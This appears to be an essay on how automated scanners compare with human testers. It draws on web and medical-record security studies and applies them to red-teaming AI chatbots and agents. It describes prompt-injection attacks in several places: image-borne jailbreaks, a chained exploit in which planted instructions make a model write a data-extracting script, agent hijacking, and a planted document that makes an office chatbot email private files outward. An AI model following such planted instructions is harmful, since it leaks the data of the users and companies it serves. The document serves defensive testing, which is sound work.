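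## What testing of deployed systems shows

Companies used automated scanners on websites and business software long before language models became products. Those scanners are easier to judge than scanners for language models, because a researcher can build an application with a known number of flaws and count how many each scanner finds.

### Sixteen planted flaws

For *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), Doupé, Cova and Vigna built a website for sharing and selling photos, put sixteen security flaws in it, and ran eleven scanners against it, some free and some costing more than $10,000. A web scanner follows a site's links to find its pages, enters hostile text into the forms it reaches, and checks the responses for signs that an attack worked. Each scanner ran three times. In the first run it had only the site's address, in the second it was given a login, and in the third it recorded the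 route while a person visited every vulnerable page.

Across all runs, the scanners together found eight of the sixteen flaws, and no single scanner found more than six. A group of students with average security skills found fifteen. The students presumably took much longer than the scanners, most of which finished within half an hour. But longer scans don't seem to have helped much, since the fastest scanner, at 74 seconds, and the slowest, at six hours, both found six flaws.

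All eleven scanners found a flaw in a search box that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. They could detect it because the site returned the code directly in its response. The flaws they all missed mostly required an account, several steps in the right order, or some idea of what the site was for. One let a customer apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the order cost nothing. Each request in that attack looks normal, so a tester has to know that a coupon should work only once. Another flaw lay behind the form for uploading pictures. No scanner could upload a picture unaided, and only two could after a person demonstrated it.

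One web scanner logged into the administrators' area by guessing the password "admin" but didn't report it. Another left working attack code in a comment on a photo and didn't report that either. Like language-model scanners, web scanners therefore fail to trigger some flaws and fail to recognise others that they have triggered. They also report flaws that don't exist, from none to 317 per run in this test. Many of these false positives arose when a scanner entered a file name, found it again on the page, and reported that the site had leaked it.

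### Four methods on medical records

*Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011), a thesis that includes work published with Laurie Williams, compared a scanner with three other methods on two systems that store patient records. The scanner was a newer version of AppScan than the one in the photo-site test. The other methods were exploratory testing, in which people attacked the systems without a plan; systematic testing, in which they followed 137 tests derived from written requirements for such systems; and static analysis, in which a program read the source code without running it. The table shows the number of confirmed flaws and the hours people spent, including time sorting real flaws from false positives.

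| Method | Flaws in Tolven | Hours | Flaws in OpenEMR | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing by people | 0 | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| Systematic testing by people | 37 | 67 | 63 | 67 |
| Scanner | 22 | 1 | 710 | 10 |
| Static analysis | 50 | 18 | 1,321 | 40 |

The scanner found by far the most flaws per hour, with 22 in Tolven and 71 in OpenEMR. The comparison is somewhat unfair to systematic testing, because its 67 hours include 60 for developing the test plan, which Austin counted in full for both systems. Without those 60 hours, systematic testing still found only about five flaws per hour in Tolven and nine in OpenEMR.

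Comparing methods by the number of flaws they find also favours automated tools. Of the scanner's 710 findings in OpenEMR, 467 were error messages that revealed technical details. Static analysis found 984 places where an attacker could insert commands into the database, but all of the system's database queries went through one function that didn't check its input properly, so a developer might have fixed most of the 984 by repairing that function.

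Of the 100 problems found by people following the plan, 66 concerned audit records, the logs that show who did what in the system. Neither tool reported any of these. A hospital needs such logs to find out who opened a patient's file, but a scanner that checks responses for faults won't detect a missing log entry.

The methods found mostly different flaws. Of the 1,371 flaws that static analysis found, exploratory testing also found five, the scanner five and systematic testing six. The two manual methods overlapped more, since systematic testing found all twelve flaws that exploratory testing had found in OpenEMR. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013) added a third record system, and the overlap was again small. All four methods missed flaws in Tolven that two students in a university class found.

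*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a record system with nearly four million lines of code. Static analysis found 823 flaws, exploratory testing 185, systematic testing 37 and two scanners together 23. Only one flaw was found by all four methods, and 97% were each found by a single method. Exploratory testing found the largest number of severe flaws, 165 compared with 142 for static analysis.

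The ranking by speed also changed, with people finding at least as many flaws per hour as the tools. Exploratory testing, which had found nothing in Tolven, came second, probably in part because a large graduate class did much of the work. How well people do evidently depends on who they are and how many take part. The small overlap between the flaws found by tools and by people is more consistent, since it appeared in all four record systems.

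### What carries over to language models

Scanners miss flaws in language models for the same reasons they missed flaws in web applications. A scanner has to reach the faulty part of a system, carry out the right steps, and recognise the result. It can't recognise when a business rule has been broken if it hasn't been given the rule, whether that rule concerns coupons or what a chatbot may promise a customer.

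Confirming a repair takes more tests with a language model than with a website. A website in the same state usually responds to the same input in the same way, so one retest can show whether the repair worked. A chatbot that failed in 20% of attempts before a repair will often pass a single retest even if it hasn't improved. Ruling out an unchanged 20% failure rate at 95% confidence takes 14 attempts in a row without a failure, and ruling out an unchanged 3% rate takes 99.

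There is also no complete list of language model flaws like the one for the photo site, and a jailbreak rarely comes from one faulty line of code that a programmer could fix. Published lists name types of risk instead, and their rankings change. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP's 2026 list moved "excessive agency" (giving a model more power than its task requires) from sixth place to third. A test that sends prompts to a model with no tools can't measure this risk.

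### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* explains that there were too many products, of too many kinds, to test entirely by hand. The team used PyRIT to write variations on prompts, run known attacks and score replies. PyRIT's scoring worked well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contained hate speech. It was less reliable for replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team asked specialists to assess some of those.

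People also decided what to test. The team recommends starting from the harm a product could cause and working back to the attacks that might cause it, while a default sweep starts from a list of attacks. Starting from the harm can save effort, because a small model doesn't need testing with attacks written in an encoding it can't read. It also takes account of how a product will be used. The same model might help with fiction in one product and summarise patient records in another, and a sweep of the model would give both products the same score.

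To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the pictures by hand. To test how a chatbot treats people in distress, team members played someone who had lost a relative or was thinking of self-harm. The team was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to define a risky answer. Without that definition, nobody could score these conversations, even if a scanner ran thousands of them.

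One model that accepts both text and images usually refused harmful requests in text, but often complied when the instructions were written in an image. A text-only scan would have made it look much safer than it was.

Other faults were in the surrounding software rather than the model. One video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, which let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by uploading a crafted file. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. Retraining the model wouldn't have fixed this fault. Jailbreak probes wouldn't have found it either, but a tool that checks for outdated software might have.

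The team also broke one product by combining several weaknesses. Testers first used prompts in a less common language to learn about the product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. A scanner testing each step separately might have recorded only the seemingly minor fact that the model revealed some function names.

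Microsoft chose these cases itself, and the paper doesn't give separate counts of the findings from PyRIT and from people. The cases are good evidence that a prompt sweep can't find some serious faults, but they don't show how common such faults are.

*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents the External Red Team Alliance, in which Microsoft works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify new risks and gain some of the knowledge its own team lacked. The 2025 paper had left open how to adapt tests to other languages and cultures. Its multilingual example, a test of the Phi-3.5 models, covered only Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English.

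### Two government institutes and OpenAI

Outside testers can find more when a developer gives them access and fixes problems during the testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two such arrangements. CAISI, the American institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons.

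Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the product worked. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Its team at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them, but then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

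A general scanner would probably have missed this combination. The attack needed both flaws in conventional software and a model that followed planted instructions, and the flaws looked useless until somebody thought to combine them. Automation still helped, since CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself in the search.

The UK institute began testing in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The testers could also switch off individual protections, and OpenAI disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access let them find out which layer had stopped an attack, while an outsider without it may see only a refusal.

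The institute and OpenAI met roughly once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers. The institute found some of its universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, by hand and others with automated attacks. It also found settings that let harmful content into or out of the product without the moderation system checking it. A scanner with access only to the model's replies can't detect this, because the replies don't show whether the moderation system checked a message.

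By the end of the testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This is OpenAI's report on its own product, and it doesn't compare the institute's work with testing done without special access, so it can't show how much the access contributed. But a single sweep before release would not have included the later rounds, in which the institute tested OpenAI's repairs.

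### An office chatbot with search and email

Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot that searches internal documents and sends email. Aracan shows how to scan an internal chatbot with garak, but testing only the model would leave much of this product untested, including search and email. The table lists some weaknesses the company might want to find and what a scan of the model would show with no documents or tools attached.

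| Weakness | Sweep of the bare model | What else the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| An employee uses a known jailbreak to get abusive text | Finds it if a probe covers it | Nothing |
| The model recommends software that doesn't exist | Finds it if a probe covers it | Nothing |
| The model follows instructions hidden in text | Shows the tendency | The real search and email tools, to show the harm |
| Search gives an employee a salary file they may not open | Misses it | The whole system and accounts with different permissions |
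| An outdated program converts uploaded documents | Misses it | An ordinary software scan |
| The system keeps no record of emails the chatbot sends | Misses it | A person who checks the logs |
| An employee gradually persuades the chatbot that a manager has approved a request | Usually misses it | The whole system and a conversation of several messages |
| A planted document makes the chatbot email private files to an outsider | Misses it | The whole system and several steps |

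Exposing the salary file requires no attack. An employee asks what a colleague earns, the search returns the file, and the model answers politely and correctly. A detector looking for harmful text would pass the reply. To catch this failure, a test has to include the company's access rules and use the real permissions. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* warns that PyRIT tests simulate roles and permissions, so the tests don't show whether the real system enforces them.

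The attack in the last row takes several steps. A supplier sends the company a document with hidden instructions, and someone saves it in a shared folder. Later, an employee asks about deliveries, the search retrieves the document, and the model follows the instructions and emails private files to the supplier. If the search retrieves the document for 30% of such questions, the model follows the instructions in 10% of those cases, and the email tool sends every email the model writes, then the attack succeeds for 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of such questions.

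A sweep of the bare model can at best estimate the 10%. If the company lets the email tool write only to colleagues, the supplier gets nothing. If the document comes up for every question, the attack's success rate rises from 3% to 10%. The model is equally easy to fool in both cases, so a bare-model score can overstate or understate the product's risk.

Testing the whole system is slow. Twenty questions about deliveries have a 46% chance of exposing a failure that occurs 3% of the time. A tester with access to the system can put the document directly into the search results, which raises the failure rate to 10% and the chance of seeing a failure in twenty questions to 88%. The tester then measures separately how often the search retrieves the document. Outsiders can't do this, but the company can. It can also build a realistic copy of the system to practise on, as OpenAI did before GPT-Red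 attacked the vending machine.

### Using both methods in one routine

A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks can't repeat all of its testing by hand each time. Companies commonly run automated tests at every release and have people investigate the results and the most dangerous parts of the system.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. A prompt sweep belongs mainly to exploitation. Before running one on the office chatbot, testers would have to map the ways in, such as the folder where staff save supplier documents. To test persistence, they would check whether a planted instruction still had an effect after the conversation ended, for instance because the chatbot had stored it in memory. OWASP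 AI Exchange's *AI security testing* similarly puts the choice between manual and automated tests after four other steps, which include understanding the system and identifying threats.

Some evidence favours starting with a broad scan. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020), teams looking for bugs in conventional software were more effective when they did only enough work on each target to get automated analysis running, then decided which targets deserved more time. A company with twenty chatbots could likewise scan all of them before choosing two or three for deep testing. The choice shouldn't depend only on the scan results, because a chatbot that can send payments may deserve more attention, even with a clean result, than one that fails often but can only answer questions about the canteen.

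Someone then has to sort the results. The two scanners that Elder and colleagues used on OpenMRS produced about 3,400 alerts but found only 23 flaws, or roughly 150 alerts per flaw. A single rule in one scanner raised 2,484 false alerts. Without that rule, the scanner's precision would have risen from 9% to around two thirds. A team can find such a rule quickly and turn it off if it reads a few alerts from each detector before reading all of them.

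Sorting matters even more if a failed test can stop a release. Suppose the company runs 200 saved probes five times each, and the detector wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200. Even a safe version would raise about five false alarms across the 1,000 replies. If any alarm blocked the release, almost no version would get through, and the staff would soon learn to ignore the test. A person should confirm each failure before it blocks a release, unless a program can check it from a record such as the outgoing mail.

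Deep testing can start from the confirmed failures and the harms the company fears most. If the sweep shows that the model sometimes follows instructions in encoded text, a tester can hide such instructions in a supplier's document and see whether they can trigger the email tool. The tester should attack the email tool even if the sweep found nothing, because a leak of private files would be damaging and the sweep barely tested for it.

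When a deep test succeeds, the team can save the attack as a new probe. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the OWASP manual, says the July draft recommended rerunning successful attacks as part of the release process. The draft also paired each confirmed attack with a way for the people monitoring the system to detect it in use. Similarly, OpenAI used the UK institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitors.

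The saved probe has to preserve the conditions that made the attack work. For the supplier's document, the team needs the document, the employee's question, the permissions and a check of the outgoing mail. Sending only the hidden text to the model, without the rest of the system, would not test the same attack. Saving several rewordings of the hidden text is also better than saving one, since a developer may have blocked only the exact text in the report.

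Repairs can create new problems too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes how Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models, and suggests that continuous attack and defence may work better than a single round. In the office chatbot, a new filter for supplier documents might block the attack but also hide half of the delivery notes. A release test should therefore include ordinary questions that the chatbot has to answer.

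### When a clean scan becomes a badge

A routine like this costs money, so a company may be tempted to run only the scan and publish the clean result. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". Their criticism covers all red teaming, but a scan is especially easy to misuse this way because it is cheap and produces a neat report.

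Security requirements for conventional software give some reason to worry. By 2010 the payment card industry's security standard already required web scanners, the same type of tool that missed at least ten of sixteen flaws on the photo site. In the United States, doctors could receive government money for using medical-record systems only if the systems were certified. Austin examined one leading certifier's 112 security tests. For 52 of them, the developer only had to provide supporting documents, and most of the requirements concerned features such as passwords and encryption. Austin broke into both an open-source system and a commercial one through common flaws that the certifier's tests would not have detected.

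The same thesis also supports the usual reply that a cheap, regular check is better than none. In Tolven, the scanner found 22 real flaws for one hour of human work, while people testing without a plan found none in fifteen hours. A small company without security staff may have no realistic alternative to a free scan, and it would be odd to advise against one because it is incomplete.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of the result. A scan that finds a real failure is useful even if the scan was narrow. A clean scan does harm if it leads the company to cancel a deeper test or a customer to trust the chatbot with private files. Austin proposed requiring products to pass basic security tests before certification begins. For the office chatbot, a confirmed failure in the scan would delay the release, and a clean scan would only allow testing of the search and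 email tools to start.
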